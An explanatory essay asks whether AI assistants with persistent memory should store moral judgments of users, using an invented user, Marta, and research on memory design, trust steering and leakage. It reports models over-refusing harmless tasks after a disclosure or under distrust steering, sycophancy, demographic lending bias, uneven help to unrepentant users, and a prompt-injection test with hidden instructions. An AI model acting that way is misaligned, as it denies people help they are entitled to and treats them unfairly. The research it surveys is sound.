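# Should AI systems form persistent judgments about the moral character of individual users?

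## What it means for an AI system to judge a user's character

An AI assistant is a program built around a large language model that answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. Until a few years ago, an assistant began each conversation with no information about the user. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now have persistent memory, which means the product stores information about a user after one conversation and supplies it to the model in later ones. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process compiles ChatGPT's memory from many past conversations, whether or not the user asked it to remember anything. Claude's memory is on by default for individual users, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

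An AI system's memory of a user holds mostly mundane details, such as their job, diet, unfinished projects or dislike of long answers. But it could also hold a conclusion that the user is honest, manipulative, dangerous or good, which the system could carry into every later conversation. Whether a system should judge users this way hardly matters in practice without memory, because any impression a model forms ends with the conversation. Once stored, the impression can last for years and affect conversations about unrelated topics.

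An invented user, Marta, asks an assistant in March, during a breakup, how to read her partner's messages. In June she asks for help with a chapter of her thriller in which a stalker follows a woman through her phone. In November she asks how to share her elderly father's location from his phone, so that she can find him if he gets lost. She doesn't say whether he has agreed. Anyone who saw only the November request would probably assume that she was worried about her father. Someone who saw all three might suspect a habit of monitoring people without their consent, or might think the requests were unrelated and that she had acted badly during a breakup, researched a novel and worried about her father.

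### How persistent memory works

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes three places where information can be stored. The model's weights, the numbers that training sets, stay fixed during ordinary use. The context is the text the model receives for the current reply. The product also keeps logs, profiles and documents outside the model and inserts some of them into the context. Whatever an assistant retains about Marta between March and November is in that outside storage, often as plain sentences she could open and read, although many users picture the model itself getting to know them.

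A fact about her passes through three steps before it affects an answer. The system writes an entry, retrieves it later, and generates an answer conditioned on it. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PGMem*, propose a memory design for long-running assistants and give each step its own function:

- Write: Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, uₜ)
- Retrieve: m = R(q, Mₜ₋₁; Pₜ₋₁)
- Generate: r = f(q, m; Pₜ₋₁)

Mₜ is the memory after turn t, uₜ the latest utterance, q the user's request, m the entries that retrieval selects, and r the reply. P is the part of memory that holds the user's persona, the system's working picture of what the user is like. P appears in both the retrieval and generation lines, so a picture of Marta can affect which old entries the model receives and how it uses them.

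*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory, explains that the model can save information when explicitly told to remember it or by its own inference. Systems also merge entries. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) gives a harmless example in which a user corrects a date format on three different days, and the three dated entries become one general statement that the user prefers the day before the month. Du calls this kind of merging fragile and hard to validate, and warns that one bad entry can pollute the memory store for many steps. A system could merge three conversations about other people's phones into a general statement about the user in the same way.

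The simplest retrieval systems paste the whole list of memories in front of the new request, which is the setup *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests. Other systems search for the entries closest to the request in wording or meaning. Such a search could match Marta's November request to her thriller, because both mention a phone and a person's whereabouts.

At the last step, the model produces an answer from everything in its context, and even a very short text can affect that answer. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave several models 176 harmless multi-step tasks under three conditions: the task alone, the task after a bland self-description, and the task after that self-description plus one sentence disclosing a mental health condition. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of the tasks when given the task alone, 38.1% with the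 bland self-description and 46.0% with the added disclosure. Refusal rates changed less in other models, and the effect of the disclosure did not hold up for every model after statistical correction. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The text also came from the prompt, not a memory store, but the result is still relevant to memory because a stored memory typically reaches the model in the same form, as a sentence about the user in its context.

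### What counts as a character judgment

A character judgment attributes to a person a stable, morally evaluated disposition, such as dishonesty or kindness. A stored item that lacks any one of these features is not a character judgment.

Judging a user's character means attributing a disposition to them, which is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way across different situations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* uses the example of a sugar cube, which is soluble even when nobody has put it in water. Similarly, "Marta is controlling" could be true throughout a month in which she controls nobody, so such a month does little to refute the judgment. The encyclopedia also notes that a single case of dishonesty need not mean that a person lacks a generally honest character.

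Judging a user's character is also a moral evaluation. On the encyclopedia's account, a trait belongs to moral character when its owner is a fitting target for attitudes such as gratitude and praise, or resentment and blame. Preferring coffee to tea is a disposition, but in most cases nobody deserves credit or blame for it. Calling a user "controlling" blames her for much the same behaviour that "likes to plan ahead for her family" might describe without blame.

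A judgment of character also implies that a trait holds across situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes the philosopher John Doris's distinction between stability, which means acting the same way in similar situations, and consistency, which means doing so across very different ones. A man may eat moderately at every restaurant he visits (stability) and still drink too much at home (no consistency). Doris accepts that people have "local" traits, tied to a narrow kind of situation, but doubts that most people have broad ones. "Marta looks for a way into her partner's phone when she fears losing him" describes a local trait. It is unflattering and may even be stable, but it has no bearing on how she treats her father. Calling her "controlling" implies something about how she treats him, as well as her colleagues, any children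 she has, and everyone she hasn't met yet.

Under this definition, a character judgment can be favorable. "Honest", "kind" and "means well" all count, and a system that relaxes its checks because of a stored compliment has judged the user as much as one that tightens them because of a stored accusation. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a related problem, in which a stored belief or attribute leads the model to agree with the user when the question calls for a neutral answer. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 97%. This overstates how often the problem occurs in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memory and question that would provoke it. The entries also concerned matters like profession, ideology and identity more than virtue. Still, the result suggests that models have trouble setting aside a flattering or congenial entry.

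### Records, scores, credentials and bans

Companies hold a lot of information about users that is not a judgment of their character, and much of the argument over whether a system "judges" people comes from confusing the two.

| What the system holds | An example for Marta | What separates it from a character judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Event record | "12 March: asked how to read her partner's messages" | A dated note of what she said or did, with no conclusion about what she is like |
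| Preference | "Wants instructions in numbered steps" | A disposition, but nobody would praise or blame her for it |
| Risk score | "Covert monitoring of a partner: 0.6" | An estimate of how likely she is to do one specified harmful thing |
| Credential | "Identity checked; works as a nurse" | A checked fact that does not depend on inference from her conversations |
| Trust tier | "Standard access" | A level of access, which may rest on identity, credentials or past conduct |
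| Ban | "Account closed for breaking the terms of use" | A sanction for conduct, which needs no theory of why she did it |

The risk score comes closest to a judgment of character, but it need not be one. An insurer charges a nineteen-year-old driver more than a forty-year-old without thinking him wicked, and a system can likewise score a user's risk of covertly monitoring someone without condemning the user. Because the score is for a specific harm, someone could in principle check it against what people with that score went on to do. It is much harder to say what would show the label "controlling" to be wrong, since it refers to no particular harm.

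Any of these can turn into a character judgment over time, and one way is through wording. *The Cognitive Functions of Linguistic Categories in Describing Persons* (Semin and Fiedler, 1988) arranges descriptions of people on four levels: verbs that describe an action ("talks to"), verbs that interpret one ("helps", "cheats"), verbs for states of mind ("likes"), and adjectives ("extraverted"). Descriptions closer to the adjective level imply something more lasting and convey more about the person, but they convey less about the situation and are harder to verify and easier to dispute. If a system notes that Marta *asked* about messages, then rewrites this as *tried to spy*, *distrusts her partner*, and finally *controlling*, the note no longer reflects the breakup. A program that has to keep its memory short has some reason to use the adjective, since it is the shortest version.

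The rules for what to keep can have the same effect. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark on how memory affects the variety of a model's answers, includes instructions for extracting memories from conversations. The instructions exclude the user's momentary emotions and one-off task requests, but allow implicit traits if a quotation from the user supports them. That seems sensible for tastes in food or music. In Marta's case, though, the system could discard her distress in March as a passing state and the thriller chapter as a one-off task, but keep an inferred trait with a real quotation attached. Memory designs also don't always separate tastes from morals. The "Trait" entries in PGMem, which Choi and colleagues describe as hypotheses about who the user is, put enduring preferences, values and habits into a single category.

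Whether a stored item is a character judgment depends on how the system uses it as well as how it is worded. Suppose the 0.6 in the table, an estimate about spying on a partner, also reduces the help Marta gets with a tenancy dispute or an advertisement for a babysitter. The system is then treating the number as a fact about her in general, even though its label hasn't changed. The same is true of an event record that makes every later answer a little colder. As a workable test, a stored item functions as a character judgment, whatever its label, if it changes how the system treats someone in situations unrelated to the original evidence, on the assumption that the person will be the same there.

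### Noticing, inferring, storing and acting

"Judging a user" also covers four acts that a designer can permit or forbid separately, and a good reason for one may not be a reason for another.

Noticing happens within a conversation. In March, the assistant can notice that the messages belong to Marta's partner, who hasn't agreed to let her read them, and decline to help. It doesn't need an opinion of Marta to do this, because the reason for declining is her partner's privacy and would apply to anyone who asked.

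Inferring a trait goes beyond recording what a user asked, to judging what she is like. Some systems do this in a separate step. *PersonaVLM* (2026) uses one prompt to estimate the user's Big Five traits from the latest interaction, and other prompts to choose which facts and habits to save. The Big Five are broad dimensions psychologists use to describe personality, such as extraversion and agreeableness. An engineer could remove the personality prompt and keep the ones that save facts.

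A system can store information about a user without inferring anything itself. It can keep a dated note of what happened. OpenAI's safety summaries, which are meant to work roughly this way, are short, temporary notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one ChatGPT conversation to another. Or Marta might say that she gets jealous and wants the assistant to tell her when she is being unreasonable. Saving that stores a trait, but she described it herself and chose the purpose for saving it.

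Once stored, a conclusion about a user can outlast the evidence for it. Both Anthropic and OpenAI warn that deleting a chat may leave behind a memory made from it. Updating the memory doesn't necessarily correct the conclusion either. In one experiment in *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), which studies how models invent details about users, the model had to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, a rule meant to copy commercial systems' tendency to retain entries. Under that rule, a new address would replace an old one, but it is hard to think of a single message that would directly contradict an entry describing the user as "controlling".

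Even when a stored entry about a user is true and the system was entitled to keep it, letting that entry change how the system later treats the user needs a separate justification. In *HUSH-Bench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this "warrant", meaning a reason in the present request for using the past. In one of their cases, a user asks for a quiet Saturday plan that will help her feel like herself again. The system has stored her interest in painting and biking, and also her gender transition. Suggesting a bike ride uses memory well, but bringing up her transition treats an everyday phrase as an invitation to discuss something she didn't raise.

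The researchers ran 2,400 harmless prompts of this general kind, each paired with a history containing one planted sensitive disclosure, and scored from 0 to 100 how much the answers drew on that history uninvited. Without memory, the scores were close to zero. With memory, GPT-5.4-mini scored between 8.9 and 26.6, depending on the memory system, and the three other models scored between 51.3 and 83.0. The histories were artificial, another model did the scoring, and many users might welcome more continuity than this test allows. Still, the models mostly used the history they were given, so a designer who permits storage without setting rules for use is in effect permitting use too.

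Such rules are easy enough to write. *HEAMS* (2026), an evaluation of memory systems for AI agents, tests one such rule with all limits on storage turned off. The system may use a sensitive memory only if its specific content is clearly necessary for the task and appropriate for the recipient. Sharing a topic with the task is not enough, and in doubtful cases the system must leave the memory out. Xu and colleagues found that adding even one sentence asking for restraint had a strong effect.

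### One request, four memory entries

Without memory, a sensible answer to Marta's November question would explain how to turn on location sharing on her father's phone and how he accepts the request. It would probably also suggest talking it over with him first, and perhaps mention what families do when a parent can no longer follow that conversation. Now suppose the system has kept something from March and the model sees it before answering.

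The entry might record a dated event: "12 March: during a breakup, user asked how to read her partner's messages. Assistant declined." The model can see that the date, the circumstances and the other person involved all differ from the present case. It would probably be slightly firmer about her father's agreement, or respond no differently. A model could still conclude from the record that Marta is "controlling", but she can dispute the facts in it, and anyone who reads it can see that she asked during a breakup.

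A topic tag such as "phone monitoring, stalking" looks more neutral but may well do more damage. It merges a real request with a fictional one and doesn't record who did what to whom. It also closely matches a question about location sharing, so a system that searches by similarity will tend to retrieve it. Marta might then get warnings about secretly tracking people, though nothing in the model's context would explain why she in particular needs them.

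The effect of a risk score depends a good deal on whether the system applies it only to what its label describes. A careful system would not use the score "Covert monitoring of a partner: 0.6" when Marta asks about her father. A less careful one might withhold all instructions for tracking a phone whenever the score is above a threshold, say 0.5. It would then refuse Marta whatever she explained about her father's health, unless her explanation also changed the score.

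The trait entry "User is controlling" applies to her father too, because a controlling person is controlling with parents as well. The November request now looks like another instance of controlling behavior. The model may refuse, lecture her on her father's independence, or ask for proof of his consent that it would not ask of other users. It may also save the request to memory as further evidence.

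PGMem shows how this could build up. At retrieval, Choi and colleagues rate an entry by the balance of evidence, using the formula (S + α) / (S + C + 2α), where S counts the retrieved entries that support it, C counts those that contradict it, and α is a smoothing constant. With α set to 1, "controlling" rates 2/3 on the March request alone. If the system also labels the thriller and the question about her father as support, the rating rises to 4/5, although the thriller is fiction and the November request looks like control mainly to a reader who already believes the entry. Contradicting evidence can lower the rating, which a flat list of traits would not allow. But few people announce that they have stopped being controlling, as they do when their tastes change in coffee or beer, which are the kind of examples PGMem uses.

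A favorable entry could also make the answer worse. If the system had stored "devoted to her family" from another conversation, the model might assume the father had agreed and leave out the line about talking to him. That would harm the father if he had already told her that he didn't want anyone following his phone.

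## Whether today's assistants already form such judgments

The four entries about Marta are invented. Research has only partly answered whether a real assistant would write one like "User is controlling", or act on it. Language models will rate a person's honesty when asked, and ChatGPT saves inferences about its users that they never asked it to save. Experimenters can also increase or decrease a model's reliance on a user's word by intervening on its internals. But each finding concerns a single step, and together they don't establish whether an assistant, on its own, forms a moral judgment of a real user and carries it from one conversation to the next.

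### Reliance on a user's word

An assistant must rely on many claims it can't verify, such as when a user says he has isolated a circuit and asks for the next step. *TRUSTMI* (Lasnier, Froger et al., 2026) tested whether something inside a language model determines how much it relies on such claims. It defines trust, following organizational psychology, as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control them. On this definition, an assistant trusts a user when it acts on a claim it can't verify and so risks giving a wrong or harmful answer if the claim is false. The researchers make no claim about what the model experiences, if anything.

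The same framework divides a person's trustworthiness into ability (competence in the matter at hand), benevolence (meaning well towards the people affected) and integrity (keeping to acceptable principles). Ability isn't a moral quality, so an assistant that doubts whether a beginner has measured a shelf correctly hasn't judged his character. Doubts about his benevolence or integrity would be closer to a moral judgment.

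Lasnier and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to write 2,000 short conversations, each with two possible replies. Both replies help the user, but only one relies on the user's claim. In an ability scenario, a volunteer on a software project wants the command that overwrites the shared copy of the code, and says he has told the others to delete their copies. The trusting reply gives him that command, while the distrustful one gives him a variant that stops if someone else has added new work. In a benevolence scenario, a mentor wants a reference letter saying that a boy handled some seed funding honestly. The trusting reply offers to vouch for the boy's integrity, while the other offers to mention his experience managing the money. In an integrity scenario, a user who has just got a date wrong proposes another. The trusting reply books it, while the other enters it as tentative and suggests checking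 the park's calendar.

None of the distrustful replies is unkind, and most people would call them ordinary caution. The integrity scenarios come closest to judging a person, because an earlier slip makes the next claim less credible. Even there, the doubt is limited to one conversation and to much the same kind of claim.

To find out whether a model has an internal setting for this, the researchers used a technique called steering. A language model processes text in layers. For each word or piece of a word, every layer produces a long list of numbers, known as activations, which the next layer works from. Steering means adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations while the model runs, without changing its weights:

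hₗ ← hₗ + α·vₗ

Here hₗ is the activations at layer l, vₗ is the list of numbers for that layer, and α sets the strength and direction. Lasnier and colleagues trained v on 1,800 of the conversations so that adding it makes the trusting reply more probable and subtracting it makes the distrustful one more probable. In one version they added it only to the user's latest message, before the model had written any reply, so any change in the answer has to start with how the model processed that message.

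Steering worked in both directions in all six models tested, two sizes each of Qwen, OLMo and Llama. The test used 200 conversations that had been held back, and another model judged which replies were more trusting. That judge agreed with human raters in 78% of 60 sampled comparisons.

The effect also extended well beyond everyday requests. AgentHarm is a test that gives a model harmful tasks with several steps, such as laundering money or posting a fake political video, and scores how much of each task the model completes. It also has harmless tasks of matching form. Llama-3.1-70B behaved very differently on both as the steering changed:

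| Steering strength (α) | Harmful-task score | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless-task score | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (strong distrust) | 11.2% | 70.1% | 35.0% | 13.3% |
| −1 | 16.4% | 61.0% | 41.4% | 2.3% |
| 0 (no steering) | 25.5% | 44.9% | 44.8% | 0.8% |
| +1 | 36.8% | 24.4% | 47.1% | 0.8% |
| +2 (strong trust) | 42.5% | 6.1% | 47.7% | 0.2% |

Mild distrust cut the harmful score by about a third and lowered the score on harmless tasks by 3.4 points. Strong distrust cut the harmful score by more than half, but the model then refused about one harmless task in eight. A smaller model, OLMo-3-7B, did worse, with its score on harmless tasks falling from 30.3% to 7.2%. A system that became this suspicious of a user would often fail to help him with harmless requests.

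The vectors are probably closer to a measure of how far to rely on a passage than to an opinion of the user. The evidence comes from another of the experiments, which used a test called AgentDojo. In this test, the user is honest and an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a list of bank transactions. When the researchers added strong distrust to both that material and the user's messages, the attacks' success rate against Qwen3.5-27B fell from 33.6% to 7.1%. When they added it only to the user's messages, the success rate did not fall in any of the six models. The vectors therefore seem to control reliance on whatever text they are added to, even text that has no character to judge, such as a list of transactions.

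The vectors also can't separate a low opinion of someone's honesty from a low opinion of their competence, since the training conversations mixed all three kinds of trust. The researchers ruled out refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as simpler explanations. The trust vectors point in almost entirely different directions from vectors that other researchers had linked to those behaviors, and steering with those other vectors didn't reproduce the results. The researchers accept that the trust vectors may still pick up something related, such as general doubt.

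More importantly for Marta, the experimenters set the level of trust themselves. They didn't measure it in conversations with real people, or test whether it would fall if Marta asked to read her partner's messages and stay low after she changed the subject. Researchers could check this by reading the model's activations during ordinary conversations, without altering them.

### Ratings of people on request

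Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, tested this more directly by asking models to judge a person the user described: a senior manager, a friend who wanted a business loan, a friend starting a nonprofit, a trip guide or a babysitter. The description signaled high or low competence, benevolence and integrity, and gave the person's gender, age and religion, which made 144 versions of each scenario. Five models from OpenAI and Google answered each version 12 times, for a total of 43,200 runs, and about 1,000 human participants answered a reduced set.

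In each run, the model read the description and gave a general opinion. It then made a decision that depended on trust, such as how much to lend or how many hours to leave a child with the babysitter. Finally, it filled in a 17-item questionnaire about the person's competence, benevolence and integrity.

The models readily made strong judgments. For the senior manager, the high-integrity description raised the models' integrity rating by an average of 3.22 points on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.28 points among the human participants. The differences were similar for competence (3.58 points for the models and 1.57 for the humans) and benevolence (3.29 and 1.49).

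The models' decisions also followed their ratings more closely than people's did. In the babysitter scenario, a simple statistical model using the three ratings and the demographic details explained 84% of the variation in GPT-5's answers and 21% of the variation in people's. Part of that gap comes from the design, since GPT-5 answered each version repeatedly, while the human answers came from about 200 people, who would naturally disagree. The models also gave their ratings in the same conversation as the decision, which may have made the two match more closely. The consistency still matters because a model that misreads a description will tend to misread it for everyone who fits, whereas a person whom one loan officer misjudges can try another.

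The models seemed more careful than people about inferring one trait from another. Human participants tended to form a single impression of a "good person", so if they rated someone as kind, they also tended to rate that person as honest. The correlation between the two ratings of the manager was 0.72 among people and between 0.13 and 0.57 among the models. A model that keeps traits apart is less likely to assume without evidence that an unkind person is also dishonest, though it could still be far too sure that the person is unkind. The separation was weaker in the loan scenario, where two of the Google models had correlations above 0.7, compared with 0.87 for people.

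The models responded to people's demographics as well as their conduct. In the loan scenario, with the three ratings held constant, GPT-5 lent men about $5,400 more than women, 60-year-olds about $23,000 more than 20-year-olds, and Muslims about $6,200 less than Christians. Other models had different biases. For example, o3-mini lent Jewish applicants about $13,900 more than Christian ones. Demographic effects were small or absent in the manager and babysitter scenarios. The human participants showed no statistically significant bias in the loan scenario, but there were only about 200 of them, so the study could easily have missed a bias.

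These results show that models can produce character judgments, and that the judgments affect the decisions they recommend. They don't show that models produce them unasked, because the prompts called for an evaluation. In the loan scenario, the prompts told the model to return a single number and guess if it didn't know. The person being judged was also never the user, and an assistant might rate a stranger's integrity harshly on request but still treat its own users alike.

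### Whether a bad impression changes the help

A better test would keep the request the same and change only what the user reveals about themselves. Yildirim's experiment did this by having the user disclose a mental health condition, and some models refused more often. But because an illness isn't a moral failing, the experiment didn't directly test whether models judge a user's character.

A former trial lawyer ran an informal version in which the users differed morally, using Claude Opus 4.6. In each of five separate chats, she wrote as a man who had received an 18-month sentence for a serious assault on his wife. The opening message ended in one of five ways, from deep remorse to none at all. After Claude replied, she always sent the same second message, which said that he couldn't attend court on 30 May because of a dentist's appointment and asked for a letter explaining this. In her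 professional opinion, Claude should decline, because a routine appointment is no excuse, the letter would make him look bad, and missing court could get him arrested.

Claude gave the essential warnings in all five chats. It didn't write the letter for either of the remorseful men. It told the most remorseful one that the letter would probably fail, explained what kind of excuse might work, and offered to talk through his options. Its tone became more distant with the neutral version. It wrote the letter for both men without remorse, but the letter for the one who said he didn't regret the assault was short and bad.

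If the lawyer is right about the letter, Claude gave the unrepentant men worse help, even though it did what they asked and, judged by refusals alone, would seem to have treated them better. Any larger study would need to grade the quality of the help, because a model can serve someone badly by doing what he asks.

The test is far too small to establish much. It used one conversation for each level of remorse, and a model's answers to the same prompt vary from run to run. She saw a similar pattern in a few other models but didn't score them.

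She also suggested sycophancy as a possible explanation. A man who says he is ashamed seems open to frank advice, while a defiant one seems to want his letter without a lecture. Claude could have matched its answer to what each man appeared to want without forming an opinion of his character. Its first replies also differed, so a warm first reply may have led to a warmer second one.

A larger experiment could separate these explanations by adding a remorseful man who insists on the letter and an unrepentant one who asks for blunt advice. If Claude was responding to what each man wanted, each would get what he asked for. If it was responding to remorse, the original pattern would remain. The test took place within single chats, so it can't show whether a bad impression would last beyond one chat.

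### What ChatGPT saves about its users

An impression lasts only if the product stores it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* examined ChatGPT histories that 80 people had obtained under European data protection law and donated. Sixty-five of them had memory entries, 2,050 in total. Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message that explicitly asked ChatGPT to save or change something, so ChatGPT saved nearly all of them without being asked. The researchers searched for words such as "remember" and "note that", so they will have missed some requests, but probably not enough to change this conclusion.

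About 52% of the entries contained psychological information, such as a note that a user feared failure, especially in major career decisions. The researchers sorted these entries into seven kinds of mental state, using GPT-4o for most of the labeling. Desires were the most common, appearing in 73% of the psychological entries, followed by intentions (16%), emotions (14%) and beliefs (11%).

The seven categories don't include moral traits, so the figures don't show how often ChatGPT recorded that someone was honest or manipulative. Still, the large share of desires is mildly reassuring. The researchers point out that goals and desires fall between passing moods and broad personality traits, and that ChatGPT mostly stored information of this middle kind. For Marta, that would mean an entry like "wants to know whether her partner is seeing someone else" instead of "controlling". The first entry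 could embarrass her, but it has little bearing on her father.

Most entries stayed close to what people had written. GPT-4o rated 77% of them as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported, although it couldn't see files that some users had uploaded. In one of the weakly supported cases, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana."

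That inference has the same form as concluding from Marta's March request that she is "controlling": someone asked for X, so she must be the sort of person who likes or does X. With music, the guess is usually right and does little harm when it's wrong.

The researchers also found that, on average, 84% of the words in each entry appeared in the user's own messages or in earlier memories. This is good evidence that ChatGPT didn't invent much, but it is a poor test for character judgments, because an entry could repeat Marta's words almost exactly and still judge her by adding a single adjective. The overlap fell to 70% when the researchers left out the user's other conversations. They suggest that earlier memories may influence later ones, so one doubtful entry could lead to more.

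These entries came from an older system, in which ChatGPT saved separate notes during a conversation. OpenAI announced a replacement on 4 June 2026, according to the technology news site Thurrott. It uses the background process that OpenAI calls dreaming, which also revises memories as time passes. In the company's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. This should prevent many outdated entries about plans and places, but probably not about traits, which have no end date.

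OpenAI says it wants memory to carry useful context forward, follow the user's preferences and stay current, and it reports improvements in its tests of all three. None of these tests measures whether the system has drawn an unfair conclusion about someone. A system could pass them all by recalling a user's camera, diet and move to a new city, and still unfairly describe her as controlling.

ChatGPT users can now check some of what it remembers about them on a memory summary page, where they can also correct or dismiss details and tell it which topics to bring up. Komando (2026) warns in *How to see and delete what ChatGPT remembers about you* that the page may not show everything ChatGPT remembers from past chats. Rojas (2026) adds in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* that, according to OpenAI's help pages, a summary built from a deleted chat can remain for another 30 days.

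In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't mention any way to see which conversation a detail came from. This would matter more for a judgment than for a fact. If the summary has Marta's city wrong, she can correct it without knowing where the mistake came from. To dispute "controlling", she would need to know that it was based on one question she asked during a breakup.

### What stored entries do to later answers

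A stored judgment would do little harm if models ignored it whenever it was irrelevant. Pulipaka and colleagues tested how well models ignore ordinary facts that are irrelevant. Besides its tests of excessive agreement, PersistBench has 200 tests of "cross-domain leakage", in which an entry about one part of a user's life improperly affects an answer about another. Such leakage would turn a note about Marta's breakup into a problem for her father.

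Each test gave the model a few stored entries and a question that it could answer well without the entries from other parts of the user's life. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53%, with a range from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 18% of the tests and Gemini 3 Pro failed 59.5%. As with the agreement tests, the researchers had searched for difficult cases, and they counted a test as failed if even one of three answers went wrong. The figures are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often leakage happens in daily use. Developers have also since replaced many of these models.

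In a control experiment, the researchers swapped the memories at random between tests, and failure rates fell to between a half and a twelfth of their former level. This helps to show that the leakage happens when an entry gives the model something to connect with the question, not simply whenever there is a memory in the context. Two common triggers were a phrase shared by the entry and the question, and a broad theme linking otherwise unrelated subjects. Marta's November request could set off both.

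The obvious remedy is to show the model only the entries that resemble the question, but this can also exclude helpful memories. When the researchers tried a strict filter, leakage fell from 50% to zero, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. When another language model chose the entries instead, leakage fell from 50% to 31% and failures to use a helpful memory rose from 19% to 27%.

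PersistBench covers jobs, beliefs, relationships and health, but doesn't single out judgments of moral character. Such judgments might leak into unrelated conversations more than other entries do, because "dishonest" is less tied to one subject than "works as a teacher." But companies might also train models to be especially careful with them. Finding out whether they leak more would require a test that includes them.

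### Missing measurements

People often explain behavior by what someone is like when the situation explains it just as well, which is called correspondence bias. Language models may have learned this bias from human writing. None of the experiments above measures it. Lerman and Dover changed the description of the person and kept the situation the same, but a test of correspondence bias has to do the reverse.

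Such a test could use Marta's March request. One group of conversations would include the breakup, another would leave it out, and a third would give her a stronger reason, such as finding threats that her partner had sent to someone else. Researchers would then ask the system for trait ratings, or let a memory system write its own entries and count the adjectives in them. If "controlling" appeared about as often in all three groups, the system would not be taking her situation into account. People could rate the same conversations to show whether the system overlooks the situation more than they do.

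It would also help to know how many moral traits current memory systems store. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* shows that outsiders can study stored memories when users donate their data, and adding a category for moral traits to the same method would give a first estimate. If the memory summary in the new version of ChatGPT leaves things out, researchers would also need the memory itself. OpenAI could do the count more easily than anyone else.

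Perhaps the most useful experiment would test how a stored entry affects a later answer. Researchers could give a model the same unrelated request, such as help with a tenancy dispute, under four conditions: no memory, a dated record of the March request, the entry "User is controlling", and the entry "User is devoted to her family". Graders who didn't know which entry the model had seen would then score the answers for accuracy, effort and warmth. If the dated record made no difference and "controlling" made the answers worse, the memory's wording would be the cause. If both made them worse, replacing adjectives with event records wouldn't be enough to protect Marta.

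## The case for remembering signs of bad intent

Marta has the most to lose if an assistant wrongly concludes that she is controlling. But if she really is monitoring people without their consent, and the assistant keeps helping because it treats each request as new, her partner and her father have more to lose than she does. The strongest argument for judging users starts from people in their position:

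1. Some harm is visible only across conversations.
2. What a person did in earlier conversations is evidence of what they will do later.
3. An assistant, or the company that runs it, can use this evidence to prevent harm.
4. So the assistant should keep a judgment of the person.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the other three claims, because a dated record of what the person did might prevent just as much harm. The argument also requires the claim that a judgment of character would provide information missing from the record.

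### Harm spread across conversations

Suppose a man tells an assistant on Monday that his former manager ruined his life and will be sorry. On Thursday, in a new conversation, he asks what time the staff entrance of an office building opens. Resenting a former manager and asking about opening times are both common. An assistant that has both conversations could recognize that the manager works in that building, and could decline to answer or ask him what he has in mind. A user could also deliberately hide a harmful project by splitting it into harmless-looking requests and making each one in a new conversation.

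An assistant can recognize some harm only by connecting separate conversations, and it needs details to do that. It can connect Thursday's question to Monday's threat only if it has stored who the manager is or where she works, and the entry "User is violent" contains neither. That entry would make the assistant more cautious about everything the man asked, including how to sharpen a kitchen knife, without giving it any particular reason to worry about the staff entrance.

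Combining conversations can also suggest a pattern that isn't there, as it might with Marta's three requests. Anyone who talks to an assistant daily for years will probably make a few pairs of requests that look sinister together.

OpenAI designed its safety summaries, short notes that ChatGPT carries from one conversation to another, for cases like the angry man's. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), a model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI says they aren't meant for personalization or long-term memory. The company keeps them for a limited time but doesn't say how long. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised it on when to create a note, how much earlier context might matter,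 and how long ChatGPT should consider that context.

The company tested the notes, together with new training in how to use them, on simulated high-risk conversations. The test used GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. When the danger emerged across several conversations, the model's safe-response performance improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm.

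OpenAI doesn't give the baselines, so it is hard to know how much safer this made anyone. If 52% is a relative increase, a model that used to respond safely in 20% of the harm-to-others cases would now do so in about 30% and still fail in most of them. A model that started at 60% would now respond safely in about 91%.

OpenAI doesn't report a false positive rate either, so we can't tell how often ChatGPT becomes guarded with someone who means no harm. It did compare everyday chats with and without the notes, and users had no meaningful preference. That is reassuring for most people, but if only a few users in a thousand had a misleading note, their worse answers would barely affect the average.

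In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. OpenAI describes them as generally accurate, but very different sets of notes could have the same factuality average. If 1 is the lowest score, two-thirds of the notes could have scored 4 and the rest 5, or five in six could have scored 5 and the rest 1. A mistake in these notes is worse than a mistake about someone's diet, because it can lead ChatGPT to treat an innocent person as a possible attacker.

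A safety summary that works as OpenAI describes records what happened, expires, and shouldn't affect the help someone gets with a tenancy dispute, so it is not a character judgment. OpenAI has therefore acted on the claim about harm across conversations without accepting the argument's conclusion. However, the model that writes the summaries could record an interpretation, such as "User has violent intentions", instead of "User said his manager would be sorry".

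### Intentions and traits

Earlier conduct can be evidence of later conduct without revealing much about character. The man who threatened his manager on Monday may have a plan by Thursday. His question is worrying for that reason, whether he has always been violent or has never hurt anyone and is having a terrible week. An intention is also narrower than a trait. This man's intention concerns one manager and one building, and it ends when he carries it out, gives it up or calms down.

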